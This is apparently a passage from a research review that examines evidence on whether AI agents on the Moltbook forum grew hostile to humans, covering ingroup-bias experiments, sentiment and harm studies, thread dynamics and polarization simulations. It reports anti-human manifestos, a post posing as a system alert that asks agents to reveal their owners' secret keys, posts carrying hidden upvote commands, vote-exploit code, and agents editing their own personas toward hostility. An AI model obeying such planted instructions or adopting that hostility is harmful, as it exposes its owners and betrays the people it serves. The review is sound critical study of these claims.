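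Qwen3 sometimes assumed a rivalry even without those instructions. It justified one neutral reply by writing "Since we are from rival groups," although the prompt had only named the groups. This fits the idea that models learn expectations about groups from human writing. But Kappa and Tilon were both groups of agents, and all six models were small, so Lee's results are only weak evidence of how larger models regard humans.

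### When giving has a cost

Wang and colleagues' agents could favor their own group without giving up anything. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether this inflates the bias. Agents with arbitrary group labels divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. In one version they could only give the points away, and in the other they could keep some.

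Among the twelve OpenAI models with a large bias when agents could not keep points, the label alone gave the ingroup member a median of about 6 extra points. When agents could keep points, this fell to about 2. For gpt-4o-mini, the model in Wang and colleagues' experiment, it fell from 2.72 to 1.53. The prompt's wording also affected the splits. With gpt-4.1-mini, deleting the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to a quarter. Wang and colleagues' prompt contained a similar sentence.

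Some of the newest models showed no such bias. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points almost exactly evenly in both versions, whatever the labels. But agents that start out fair can still copy unfair behavior. Chen gave agents invented records of ten earlier rounds in which each group had favored itself, then let them divide points that they could also keep. GPT-6 Astra gave its own side 5.6 more points than the other, Sonnet 5.5 gave it 5.7 more, and Opus 5.5 gave it only 0.8 more. When the records showed everyone dividing evenly, favoritism almost disappeared in every model. When they showed the agent's own group favoring the other side, all 18 models favored the other side too.

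Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do, and that a group label alone inspires little loyalty in them. If so, an agent on a forum would be affected more by how other agents there treat humans than by knowing that it is an agent. The experiment supports this only for dividing points among agents, since it involved no humans and no discussion.

Chen also varied the offender's group while keeping the offense the same. Several of the older or smaller models treated a cheater from their own group more leniently than one from the other group, by 1 to 4.3 points out of ten. Being wronged by the other group had no consistent effect on favoritism. After the other group had excluded, blamed and robbed an agent's group for five rounds, GPT-4o favored its own group by 2.4 points more, while GPT-5.1 favored its own by 2.0 points less. If threat turns loyalty into hostility,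 as Brewer claims, one would expect a more uniform response.

### Telling models that they are AI

In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani did make being an AI the relevant identity. They told 12 open-weight models that each was an AI assistant in a study with other AI assistants and humans. Each model answered a question with one correct answer after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong one. The researchers measured how often the model switched from its own answer to theirs. They repeated the experiment with groups based on model family and with arbitrary groups called Blue and Green. Without any group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

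| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models favored other AI assistants, following them significantly more often than they followed unlabeled participants, but showed no significant penalty for humans relative to the same baseline. The penalty for an outgroup was far larger when the groups differed only by color.

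Soffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why humans might be an exception. Developers train models to defer to people, which may cancel any tendency to discount an outgroup. Or the models may have assumed the unlabeled participants were human. The baseline would then already have been a human majority, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a penalty.

Trusting someone's answer is also different from liking them. Most of the questions were about science or logic, and a model might expect an AI to do well on those without thinking less of people. The difference between AI and human majorities was also no longer significant when the researchers asked the models to reason before answering. In that case, the models followed the unlabeled majority only 6.7% of the time.

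Models discounted a wrong answer from another model family much more than one from humans. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also used model family as the group label, but with agents that interacted, and found that prompted identity reduced cooperation. If a forum showed which model each agent runs on, its agents might therefore divide by model family, such as Llama against GPT, before they united against humans.

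## January to March 2026: did Moltbook grow more hostile to humans as it grew?

Within three days of Moltbook's opening, some of its most prominent posts were attacks on humans. An account called "evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", calling humans a failure and promising to end the human age. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* covered the threat and experts' suspicions of a hoax. Fortune (2026) quoted Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought humans had probably written some of the content.

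Two early studies seemed to confirm that agents were radicalizing one another. Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 31 January 2026) rated the platform's risk as "critical" and reported that sentiment had fallen 43% in three days. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of harmful posts was larger in busier hours and reached two thirds in the busiest hour. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues suggested that agents in a crowd seemed to enter a "frenzy" in which they followed the group's mood instead of their own judgment.

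### What fell by 43%

Riegler and Gautam collected 19,802 posts by 8,827 agents, nearly half of everything on the platform at the time. They scored each post with two programs, TextBlob and VADER, which estimate tone largely from positive and negative words, and averaged the two scores on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean score fell 43% in three days, from 0.454 on 28 January to 0.340 on the 29th, 0.266 on the 30th and 0.257 on the 31st. Over the whole period, 66.6% of posts were positive and 14.3% were negative.

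The first of these means is based on very little data. Jiang and colleagues counted only 39 posts on 28 January, most of them greetings and other small talk, followed by 351, 6,565 and 37,420 over the next three days. The mean fell by only 0.009 between the last two days, which account for 99% of the posts.

Tone also differs from attitude to humans. Complaints about broken software lower the score, and Riegler and Gautam linked the low mean in the "builds" community to technical frustrations. The "blesstheirhearts" community had one of the highest means, at 0.41, although the German broadcaster DW described it as a place for affectionate complaints about human users.

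### Which posts were harmful

Jiang and colleagues studied 44,376 posts from before 1 February. Two people labeled each post in a sample of 381 as safe, edgy, toxic, manipulative or malicious. GPT-5.2 matched about 92% of the human labels on that sample and then labeled the rest. Posts labeled toxic, manipulative or malicious counted as harmful and made up 18.6% of posts.

A harmful post doesn't have to mention humans. The researchers' example of a toxic post is one in which an agent mocks another agent, KingMolt, for crowning himself king. Their example of a malicious post is a request for agents to reveal their owners' secret keys, disguised as a system alert.

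Harm varied greatly by topic. Among posts about technology, 93% were safe, while among those about politics, 40% were safe and 37% were toxic. Among posts giving abstract opinions, for example about philosophy or power, 30% were toxic and 17% were manipulative. Malicious posts were most common in economics, at 6%. As the platform grew, socializing fell from 61.5% of posts on 28 January to 31.8% on 31 January, while abstract opinion rose to 22.1%. That change alone would tend to raise the average level of harm.

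The correlation between the number of posts in an hour and the share of those posts that were harmful was 0.769, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Hours with ten posts or fewer had almost no harmful ones, while in hours with 1,000 to 5,000 posts an average of 9.85% were harmful. But because the platform was growing so fast, the busy hours also came later, when the agents and topics were different, so we can't conclude from the correlation that crowding made agents behave worse.

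### The "No more humans" flood

The busiest hour began at 16:00 UTC on 31 January and contained 4,995 harmful posts, or 66.71% of the total. A timeline in the 10a Labs report *When Agents Talk* explains most of them. At 16:06, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute, offering to trade karma, Moltbook's reputation score, under the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans". Hackerclaw and a second account, thehackerman, published 5,295 such posts that day. 10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled both.

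At 16:33 the same two accounts began a second campaign, posting 1,019 friendly greetings within two minutes, with hidden commands to upvote and follow the accounts. The two accounts therefore wrote about 6,020 of the hour's roughly 7,490 posts. Even if every post by everyone else had been harmful, at least 3,500 of the 4,995 harmful posts would have come from these two accounts.

This one hour accounted for 61% of the harmful posts in Jiang and colleagues' data and 86% of the toxic ones. Without it, the harmful share of posts falls from 18.6% to 8.8%, and the toxic share from 10.4% to 1.8%. The hour also contains a third of the posts labeled as abstract opinion, so it probably explains much of that topic's high toxicity. GPT-5.2 must have assigned different topics to nearly identical messages, because no topic received more than 3,157 posts during the hour.

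A post titled "$SHIPYARD – We Did Not Come Here to Obey" appeared at 15:13, shortly before the surge, and Jiang and colleagues suggested that such rhetoric might have contributed to it. But the operator had published a first test post with the "No more humans" text at 04:24, nearly eleven hours earlier. Jiang and colleagues also suggested that the repeated slogans could be a mechanism of social contagion, but the flood shows only that one operator could repeat a message thousands of times.

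### Twenty-one friendly posts for each hostile one

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, reached a much less alarming conclusion. Their data cover 27,269 agents and 137,485 posts over nine days, up to 5 February. They searched the posts for keywords and found 13,644 pro-human posts (9.9%) and 646 anti-human ones (0.5%), a ratio of 21 to 1. They described the anti-human posts as marginal and often satirical.

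Those nine days include 31 January, yet the 646 anti-human posts counted are far fewer than the 5,295 posts in the "No more humans" flood. Either the keywords didn't match the slogan or the archive lacks most of the flood. Adding the flood to the anti-human posts would reduce the ratio to about 2.3 to 1. The ratio therefore compares numbers of posts, and is weak evidence of how many agents disliked humans. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keywords may overcount or undercount. Some of the friendly posts may also reflect the wording of Moltbook's instruction file.

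The studies differ largely because they measured different things.

| Method | Period | What it detects | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative words | 28–31 January | Cheerful or gloomy tone, on any subject | Mean fell from 0.454 to 0.257 |
| Five levels assigned by a language model | Up to 31 January | Insults, manipulation and scams, whoever the target | 18.6% of posts harmful |
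| Keywords about humans | 28 January to 5 February | Friendly or hostile wording about humans | 21 pro-human posts for each anti-human one |

Zhang and colleagues also found that the tone of posts became much less cheerful, with its score falling from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours. The same data contained far more friendly posts about humans than hostile ones.

The highest-scoring posts were quite different from the average post. Posts that Zhang and colleagues flagged as attacks, a category that includes anti-human rhetoric and attempts to manipulate agents, had a mean score of 309, against 51 for other posts. The top post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, 27 times the number of agents in the data.

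A post's score is poor evidence that agents agreed with it. One agent published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. Riegler and Gautam recorded a score of 65,306 for "TOTAL PURGE", while Zhang and colleagues reported 190 for a post with the same title and author.

### When only the mix of posters changes

A rising share of hostile posts doesn't show that any agent became more hostile, because the new posts may come from different agents. Suppose that 2% of posts by mild agents are hostile, compared with 50% of posts by provocateurs, and that these rates never change. If the provocateurs' share of all posts grows from 10% to 40%, the hostile share rises from about 7% to about 21%.

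| | Early posts | Hostile | Later posts | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild agents | 900 | 18 | 6,000 | 120 |
| Provocateurs | 100 | 50 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 (6.8%) | 10,000 | 2,120 (21.2%) |

The hostile share triples even though no agent has influenced another. It can rise even while every agent becomes less hostile. If the hostile rates fell to 1% for mild agents and 40% for provocateurs, the later posts would include 60 and 1,600 hostile ones respectively. Together these would make up 16.6% of the later posts, still more than twice the early share.

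Only 217 agents had posted or created a community on Moltbook before 30 January, compared with 12,684 by the end of the 31st. The early agents therefore made up less than 2% of those active by then, so the platform's average tone was almost no evidence of whether they had changed. Zhang and colleagues compared the fall in tone to "Eternal September", when a rush of newcomers diluted the existing culture of early internet forums.

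Even the number of accounts can mislead. Li found that 31% of 22,020 early agents had names that looked mass-produced, including 167 variations on "coalition_node". If one person created a batch of hostile agents, it could look as if hundreds of agents had independently become more hostile.

Wilson and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that agents' behavior depends mainly on their persona files and little on social feedback. Any rise in hostility is therefore more likely to come from a change in which agents are posting than from agents influencing one another. But some agents can edit their own persona files, and Wilson and colleagues mention documented cases in which this led to hostile behavior.

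### Did talk about identity bring agents together?

Zhang and colleagues also counted words associated with "tribal identity", meaning a bond with one's own group. Such words appeared in 47% to 67% of the content in the first two days, when agents were introducing themselves, but in only 14% from the fifth day on, when agents more often discussed economics and governance. The posts from the first two days were also the most cheerful. This is weak evidence that talk of a shared identity is not enough to produce hostility, since there were only about 390 posts in those two days.

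In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues divided agents with at least three posts into quarters by how densely they used words such as "consciousness" and "autonomy", and counted how many different agents each one had interacted with.

| Use of identity language | Agents interacted with | Posts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| Second quarter | 31.1 | 12.3 |
| Third quarter | 35.4 | 11.9 |
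| Highest quarter | 22.1 | 10.1 |

The agents that wrote most about consciousness interacted with 38% fewer agents than those in the third quartile but 23% more than those in the lowest, so the paper's summary that they "interact least" is wrong. Up to a point, agents that wrote more about it had more contacts. An agent's design could explain both its heavy use of this language and its fewer contacts, since an owner who writes a reflective persona may also make the agent less active. An agent that wonders whether it is conscious is not necessarily claiming to belong to a group.

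Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, searched data from 19 April to 3 May for explicit claims about agents as a group. A post counted as a strong claim if it referred to AI agents collectively, as in "we agents", and did at least two of three other things: said that agents share a situation, distinguished them from others, or judged what they are owed, obliged to do or threatened by. A language model found 78 strong claims in 1,362 posts, most of them about news events.

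These claims came from only 26 of 227 authors, and two authors wrote 44% of them. Posts with a strong "we agents" claim drew no more comments than comparable posts without one, whereas posts about news events drew 27% to 60% more than other posts. The classification is uncertain, because a second model confirmed only 19 of 50 strong claims.

### Measurements after the first weeks

Two later studies used nearly the same harm categories as Jiang and colleagues. The second row of the table leaves out the hour of the flood.

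| Data up to | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 10.4% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| 31 January, without the flood hour | 1.8% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| 13 February | 3.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 9 March | 3.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 27.6% |

The February figures come from 10a Labs and still include the flood. 10a Labs' reviewers disagreed with the classifier most often about manipulative posts, the category that grew most between the first two studies. The March figures come from Zerhoudi and colleagues and cover mostly comments (84% of items) rather than posts.

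Much of the apparent rise by March probably comes from the change of method. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program that gives each item the label of the examples it most resembles. It rated 67% of technology items and 0.2% of political ones as safe, compared with 93% and 40% in the January study. It also rated a third of all items as edgy, four times the January share. A stricter classifier is a simpler explanation for these differences than agents becoming more provocative on every subject.

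Changes to Moltbook's rules also kept altering the mix of posts. On 25 February the platform introduced its arithmetic puzzles for new posts and relaxed its advice against following many accounts. In the following week, daily posts rose from about 12,200 to 31,600, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Li found that anti-human posts became less common after the platform's restart in February, so hostility to humans may not have followed the same course as harmful posts in general.

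Later assessments have mostly been less alarming than Simula's. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) examined 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and called the platform "more of a harmless slopocalypse", a mass of low-quality text. Researchers have mainly used the largest collection, which Garcia and his coauthors described in a paper revised in October 2026, to study activity and popularity.

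For the period after March, Cha and Kim come closest to measuring "us" and "them". In a sample of 300 posts that weren't about news events, 5% distinguished agents from some other group, compared with 26.7% of posts about legal and regulatory news. The other group was most often AI companies, regulators or humans in general, and a post could draw the distinction without hostility. The study has no comparable figure for January, so it can't show whether such posts had become more or less common.

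## January to April 2026: what happened inside Moltbook's threads

Escalation takes place between a message and its replies, so the share of hostile posts on a platform doesn't measure whether agents inflame one another. Moltbook's agents rarely replied to comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 519,297 posts with at least one comment, and in 85.6% of these threads no comment received a reply. Only about 0.5% reached depth 3, where the invented thread about ignored summaries arrived at "humans are obsolete." In 91.4% of the threads, the agent that wrote the opening post never commented.

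In 58,747 of the busier threads, one agent other than the author dominated the comments and wrote at least five, so these threads were not really conversations. Such a thread could become harsher simply because that agent kept posting.

*Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) measured how deep threads went in Moltbook's first week. Posts with any comments received 5.57 direct replies on average. Each direct reply received an average of 0.153 replies, and each of those received 0.008, so a thousand such threads would contain only about 7 comments at the third level. Overall, 9.6% of comments received a reply, compared with 36.2% in a sample from six Reddit forums about programming and AI. In Moltbook's philosophy communities, where one might expect to find manifestos about humans, only 1.8% of comments did.

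The studies disagree about how many threads reached depth 2. Eziz's averages imply that about 37% of threads with comments did, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found 14.4%. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) put replies to replies at only 0.5%, using data up to 28 February. Missing comments may explain some of the difference, because Moltbook's interface returned only part of a deep thread. But the first two studies both imply that fewer than 1% of threads reached depth 3.

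Most Moltbook threads ended at depth 1, so even agents inclined to escalate had little room to do so over many replies. In the simple reply model, even the harsher writers needed several replies to approach their long-run level of harshness.

Agents can also influence one another in a flat thread if they read the existing comments before adding their own. Feng and colleagues found that agents tended to disengage from hostile content, but that later conflict was significantly more likely in threads with early conflict. The researchers interpret this as contagion, but all the comments in a thread share an opening post, so a provocative post could cause both the early and the late conflict.

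Open disagreement seems to have been rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates to judge how each comment related to the message before it. It found support in 34.18% of cases, no argumentative connection in 64.55% and conflict in just 0.01%. Such a low rate of conflict suggests that the classifier missed some disagreements. The rate is also weak evidence about hostility to humans, since agents who complain about humans together are agreeing with one another. Every reply in the invented thread supports the one before it. In Smith's experiments with people, agreement about a stereotype seemed to make a group more hostile.

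### Where the anti-human messages were

Li searched two weeks of posts and comments for phrases such as "humans are", "obsolete" and "superior to humans". Of the matching messages, 97.1% were opening posts, which suggests that agents seldom became hostile to humans by replying to one another.

The true figure is probably lower, because Li had all the posts from this period but only 11.6% of the comments. If the missing comments matched as often as the others, opening posts would account for about 80% of matches, even though comments outnumbered posts by 17 to one. The phrases are also a crude test, since "humans are" matches "humans are kind" and "obsolete" matches a remark about old software. The search probably missed more hostility in replies than in posts, because a reply such as "mine never reads anything either" continues a complaint about humans without using any of the listed phrases.

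Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach on 31 January, and owners had to reconnect their agents. The share of posts matching the anti-human phrases fell from 0.43% before the breach to 0.06% after the restart. Li concludes that people had been prompting much of this content. That may be true, but another of Li's findings weakens the drop as evidence. Accounts with irregular timing, which Li treats as a sign of human involvement, made up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart. If the people behind these accounts came back first, their absence can't explain the drop. The other five themes Li tracked also became rarer, by factors of 1.6 to 3.9, so part of the drop reflects a general change in what agents posted.

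The early posts, whoever wrote them, didn't lead to a growing number of similar ones. The drop is in posts only, so it can't show what happened in the replies.

### What the half-lives measure

Li also reports that human influence on a thread has a half-life of 0.58 reply levels, compared with 0.72 for threads started by autonomous agents. This might sound like a measure of how fast hostility fades, but what decays is the average number of words in a message. Li fitted the curve

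y(d) = A·e^(−λd) + c

where y(d) is the average length at depth d, c is the length at which messages settle, A is how far the opening post exceeds it, and λ is the rate at which that excess shrinks. The half-life, ln(2)/λ, is the number of reply levels it takes for the excess to halve.

| Who started the thread | Words at depth 0 | Words at depth 1 | Words at depth 2 | Reported half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
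| Accounts with irregular timing | 119 | 65 | 16 | 0.58 |
| Accounts with regular timing | 67 | 68 | 38 | 0.72 |

The averages don't fit these curves well. With a half-life of 0.58, the first drop in length should be more than three times the second. The actual drops were 54 and 49 words, so the decline was nearly linear. In the threads started by regular accounts, messages didn't get shorter until depth 2.

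Only 267 threads reached depth 2, and both groups came from them, so a few unusually long or short replies could shift the averages considerably. Even with better data, the half-lives would measure only how quickly messages get shorter, and a message as short as "Humans are obsolete" can still be extreme.

### Toxic comments under toxic posts

Comparing the labels of posts and comments gives the most direct evidence about replies. Only 29.8% of toxic comments were under toxic posts, so Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute toxicity mainly to commenters. The table compares the equivalent percentage for each label with that label's share of all posts and comments.

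| Label | Share of all items | Comments under a post with the same label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39.2% | 61.0% | 1.6 |
| Edgy | 33.3% | 59.2% | 1.8 |
| Toxic | 3.1% | 29.8% | 9.5 |
| Manipulative | 17.3% | 38.9% | 2.2 |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 19.9% | 2.8 |

Toxic comments appeared under toxic posts nearly ten times as often as the overall share of toxic items would predict. The equivalent ratio for safe comments can't exceed 2.6, because 39.2% of all items were safe, so comparing the two ratios exaggerates the difference. On a scale where 0% is the match expected by chance and 100% is a perfect match, toxic comments score 28% and safe comments 36%. By this measure, toxic comments are somewhat less closely tied to their posts than safe comments are, though still far from independent of them.

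The 3.1% is also an imperfect baseline because the right one is the share of all comments that are under toxic posts, which would be higher if toxic posts attract more comments. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that Moltbook posts with a negative tone received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. If toxic posts had the same advantage over all other posts, about 10% of comments would be under them, and the match would be about three times the chance level instead of ten times.

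A shared subject could produce some of the remaining match. Political posts are often toxic and attract political comments, which are often toxic too, even if no commenter reacts to a post's tone. Zerhoudi and colleagues' figures for nine topics allow a rough estimate of how much this explains. If every comment had the same topic as its post, and the post's toxicity had no effect on the comment's within a topic, about 6% of toxic comments would be under toxic posts. That is well short of 29.8%, but the topics are very broad. "Viewpoint", for example, includes both reflections on beauty and arguments about who should hold power.

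The labeling method could mark a comment as toxic just because it discussed the same subject as a toxic post. The researchers took 44,376 labeled posts and grouped those under each label into 20 clusters by meaning. They then gave every other post or comment the label of the cluster closest to it in meaning. If a post calls a politician a parasite and a comment replies that "calling him a parasite helps nobody", the comment may be closest to the same toxic cluster as the post, even though it objects to the insult.

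The behavior of individual accounts is better evidence for Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion. Among the ten accounts with the most harmful content, six had harmful shares between 63% and 66%, and only about a quarter of each one's comments matched the topic of the post. These agents seem to follow a fixed script regardless of the thread. But they are a few extreme accounts, and the ten together produced only a fifth of the harmful content. *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) found that both an agent's identity and the context affected the emotion of its comments, most of which were neutral.

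The match also can't show whether threads escalated. About 70% of toxic comments were under posts that weren't labeled toxic, and many of these comments were presumably harsher than the post. But the figure excludes the opposite case, mild comments under toxic posts.

### Counting moves up and down

To settle the matter, researchers would need to count how many replies are harsher than the message they answer and how many are milder. The table shows invented results for 1,000 replies in threads about humans.

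| Message being answered | Neutral reply | Grievance in reply | Contempt in reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 540 | 50 | 10 | 600 |
| Grievance | 150 | 120 | 30 | 300 |
| Contempt | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

In this example, 90 replies are harsher than the message they answer and 210 are milder, so the threads de-escalate overall. Yet half of the 80 contemptuous replies answer contemptuous messages, which make up only a tenth of the messages answered. Replies can therefore strongly match the tone of the messages they answer even when threads de-escalate.

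Contempt is also nine times as likely in a reply to contempt (40%) as in a reply to anything else (about 4.4%). Contagion could explain this, but so could agents' choice of threads. Suppose quarrelsome agents wrote 160 of the replies, half of them to contemptuous messages, and express contempt half the time whatever they are answering. They would write 40 contemptuous replies to contempt and 40 to other messages. If no other agents express contempt, these are exactly the numbers in the table.

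To test for contagion, researchers would therefore have to check whether the same agent writes more harshly when it answers a harsher message on the same subject. They would have to exclude agents' replies to themselves and duplicate messages from scripts, and find enough agents that had answered both harsher and milder messages. Even then, an agent's owner might have changed its instructions between the two replies. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they choose the message the agent reads, as *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* did by planting a toxic first reply.

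In human comment threads, replies can follow the tone of the message they answer without the thread escalating. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) analyzed 1.25 million comments on news sites, using toxicity ratings from people. Replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments, but the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points per level of thread depth.

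When Yue had the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 rate the same comments, toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 points per level of reply depth. The model often rated comments as hostile because they contained the word "you". Among comments that people considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Deeper replies address someone more often, so they looked more toxic. Replacing "you" with "they" in a sample of the comments removed two thirds of the false rise.

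This matters for Moltbook because researchers have often used language models to label its content. The question "Did your human ignore you when you told them?" is sympathetic but contains three such words. The bias may be weaker in text written by agents, since Yue found it on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages but not in conversations between people and chatbots. Any claim that Moltbook's deeper threads were more hostile would still need a check against human ratings.

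### What replies to negative messages were like

Ben chaabane and colleagues came closest to running this test on Moltbook. They classified nearly 1.5 million comments, written up to 6 May 2026, as negative, neutral or positive, and compared each comment with the message it replied to.

| Comments | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 19.61% | 53.80% | 26.60% |
| Replies to negative messages | 29.67% | 53.36% | 16.97% |

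Replies to negative messages on Moltbook were 10 percentage points more likely than the average comment to be negative and 10 points less likely to be positive, so agents tended to follow the tone of what they answered. One paper concluded that agents mostly neutralize negativity, because just over half of these replies were neutral. But neutral comments were equally common across the platform.

The platform totals allow a rough estimate of how often replies changed a thread's tone. If about 24% of replies answered a negative message, then about 17 of every 100 replies were neutral or positive responses to a negative message, and about 13 were negative responses to a neutral or positive one. Replies to negative messages would also be about 1.8 times as likely to be negative as other replies. On these estimates, as in the invented table, replies tend to resemble the messages they answer, but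 threads become less negative overall.

Part of this cooling occurs because negative posts attract more comments than other posts. They made up 8% of posts but received 24% of comments. Even agents that ignored a post's tone would therefore write comments that were less negative, on average, than the posts they answered.

These results are only indirect evidence about hostility, because a negative tone needn't be directed at anyone. The classifier's labels differed from human judgments on 16% of a test sample, and these errors would create false shifts in tone in both directions. The table combines all subjects and authors, so it can't separate contagion from agents' choice of threads.

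### Whether agents changed afterwards

An agent might write one angry reply and then carry on as before. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether taking part in a thread affected an agent's later posts. They took the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post and the 20 it wrote afterwards, and compared how similar in meaning each set was to the post it had commented on. (The first author is Ming Li, not Ning Li, who wrote *The Moltbook Illusion*.)

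If an agent that usually wrote about code commented on a manifesto and then began writing manifestos, its posts would become more similar to the one it had commented on. On average, the similarity didn't change. The result was almost the same when the researchers used random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on, so neither the comment nor the post seems to have changed what agents wrote about.

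Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learned from votes. They took each agent's posts in groups of ten, picked out the highest- and lowest-scoring 30%, and checked whether the next ten posts were more like the popular ones. They were not, and randomly shuffling the scores gave almost the same result. Agents that posted more changed less over time, and those that did change did not move in a common direction.

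This is fairly strong evidence against Moltbook's threads having gradually converted agents to a shared hostility. It is weaker evidence against contagion within a thread, because the researchers examined agents' later posts rather than their replies. Measures of meaning also respond more to subject than to tone, so an agent that had always written about its owner could become much more bitter and its posts would still score as similar in meaning. The main test required at least 40 posts per agent, which favors prolific accounts, many of them running scripts.

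Feng and colleagues found that agents moved further from their written personas after their most successful post. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because an agent can drift from its persona without moving towards whatever won it votes.

### A forum almost without downvotes

On human forums, readers can discourage hostility by downvoting it. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit. On Moltbook, they made up 0.6% of votes on posts, and 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes in total.

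The ten authors with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, or 368 upvotes per downvote. The ratio for the whole platform was about 196, so voters didn't penalize these authors more than others. One account was a partial exception, since almost everything it wrote was harmful and it received 165 of the 218 downvotes.

The lack of downvotes doesn't show that agents approved of hostile posts, because Moltbook's official checklist had no voting step until about 1 March, and the new step told agents to upvote what they enjoyed. When automated posts about a trading token flooded the platform in February, some agents objected in writing. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the automated posts in communities unrelated to tokens, and 34% of the 886 were complaints.

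Downvotes can restrain hostility by teaching authors what others dislike and by making hostile messages less visible. Teaching authors probably wouldn't have worked on Moltbook, because agents didn't adjust their posts to the votes they received. Hiding hostile posts could still have worked, since an agent can't react to a post it never sees. Without downvotes, little on Moltbook pushed a hostile post out of view, and negative posts drew more comments than others. Hostile posts may therefore have had many chances to influence a first reply, though few threads lasted long enough for that influence to build.

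## February 2025 to September 2026: do language-model agents polarize when they discuss?

Live forums don't record agents' opinions before and after a discussion, so researchers test for group polarization in simulations. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew replaces every part. They chose it because it has no correct answer for a model to favor. Each agent had an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each exchange, one agent argued for its view. The other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, and could move one step along the scale.

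In some runs the agents discussed the statement that the ship was still the same, and in others the statement that it was completely different. They came to agree with whichever statement they discussed, whether their opinions at the start were spread evenly or split about equally between strong agreement and strong disagreement.

### An opening statement has an advantage

The agents moved towards the statement because they didn't treat arguments for and against it equally. Mistral 7B agents usually accepted arguments from agents that agreed with the statement and resisted arguments from those that disagreed. Llama 3 8B agents accepted most arguments from either side, but when the group began divided, they too accepted supporting arguments almost every time and opposing ones less often.

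Suppose agents accept 90% of the arguments for a statement and 30% of those against it. If 100 doubters each hear a supporter and 100 supporters each hear a doubter, 90 agents move towards the statement and 30 move away. The group drifts towards agreeing with the statement even though the two sides are equally large and argue equally well.

If agents on a forum behave this way, they will tend to agree with a thread's opening claim, whether it is "humans never listen" or "humans listen well". Agreement is also different from polarization. In the runs that began divided, the agents converged on "agree", a milder view than any they had started with.

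The advantage had limits. When all 140 agents began by disagreeing, 101 of them strongly, the Mistral agents still came to agree with the statement. Since nobody agreed at the start, they can't have done so by moving towards one another. They presumably moved a step away from arguments they rejected. The Llama agents never came to agree. When the statement was that the ship was completely different, strong disagreement became even more common among them, which does count as group polarization. Depending on the model, a complaint that its first readers all reject might therefore fail to persuade later ones.

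Both models are small and old, but some newer ones also yield in discussion. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) gave groups of ten agents personas committed to opposite sides. When the agents answered repeatedly without hearing from one another, they all stayed on their own side. Discussion made disagreement collapse among agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and a fifth of the Claude agents switched sides. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash held their positions.

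### The French experiment, with agents

The closest test of group polarization is in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, in which Xuan Liu and colleagues recreated Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment. Four agents began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the original scale from −3 to +3, with a mean of 1.5. They discussed one question until they agreed, and then each gave a new rating. The researchers ran this in 24 configurations, eight for each of three models, varying the wording of the agents' profiles and the instructions.

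The mean rating shifted by −0.09 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between configurations. The uncertainty in that average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of configurations:

0.56 / √24 ≈ 0.114

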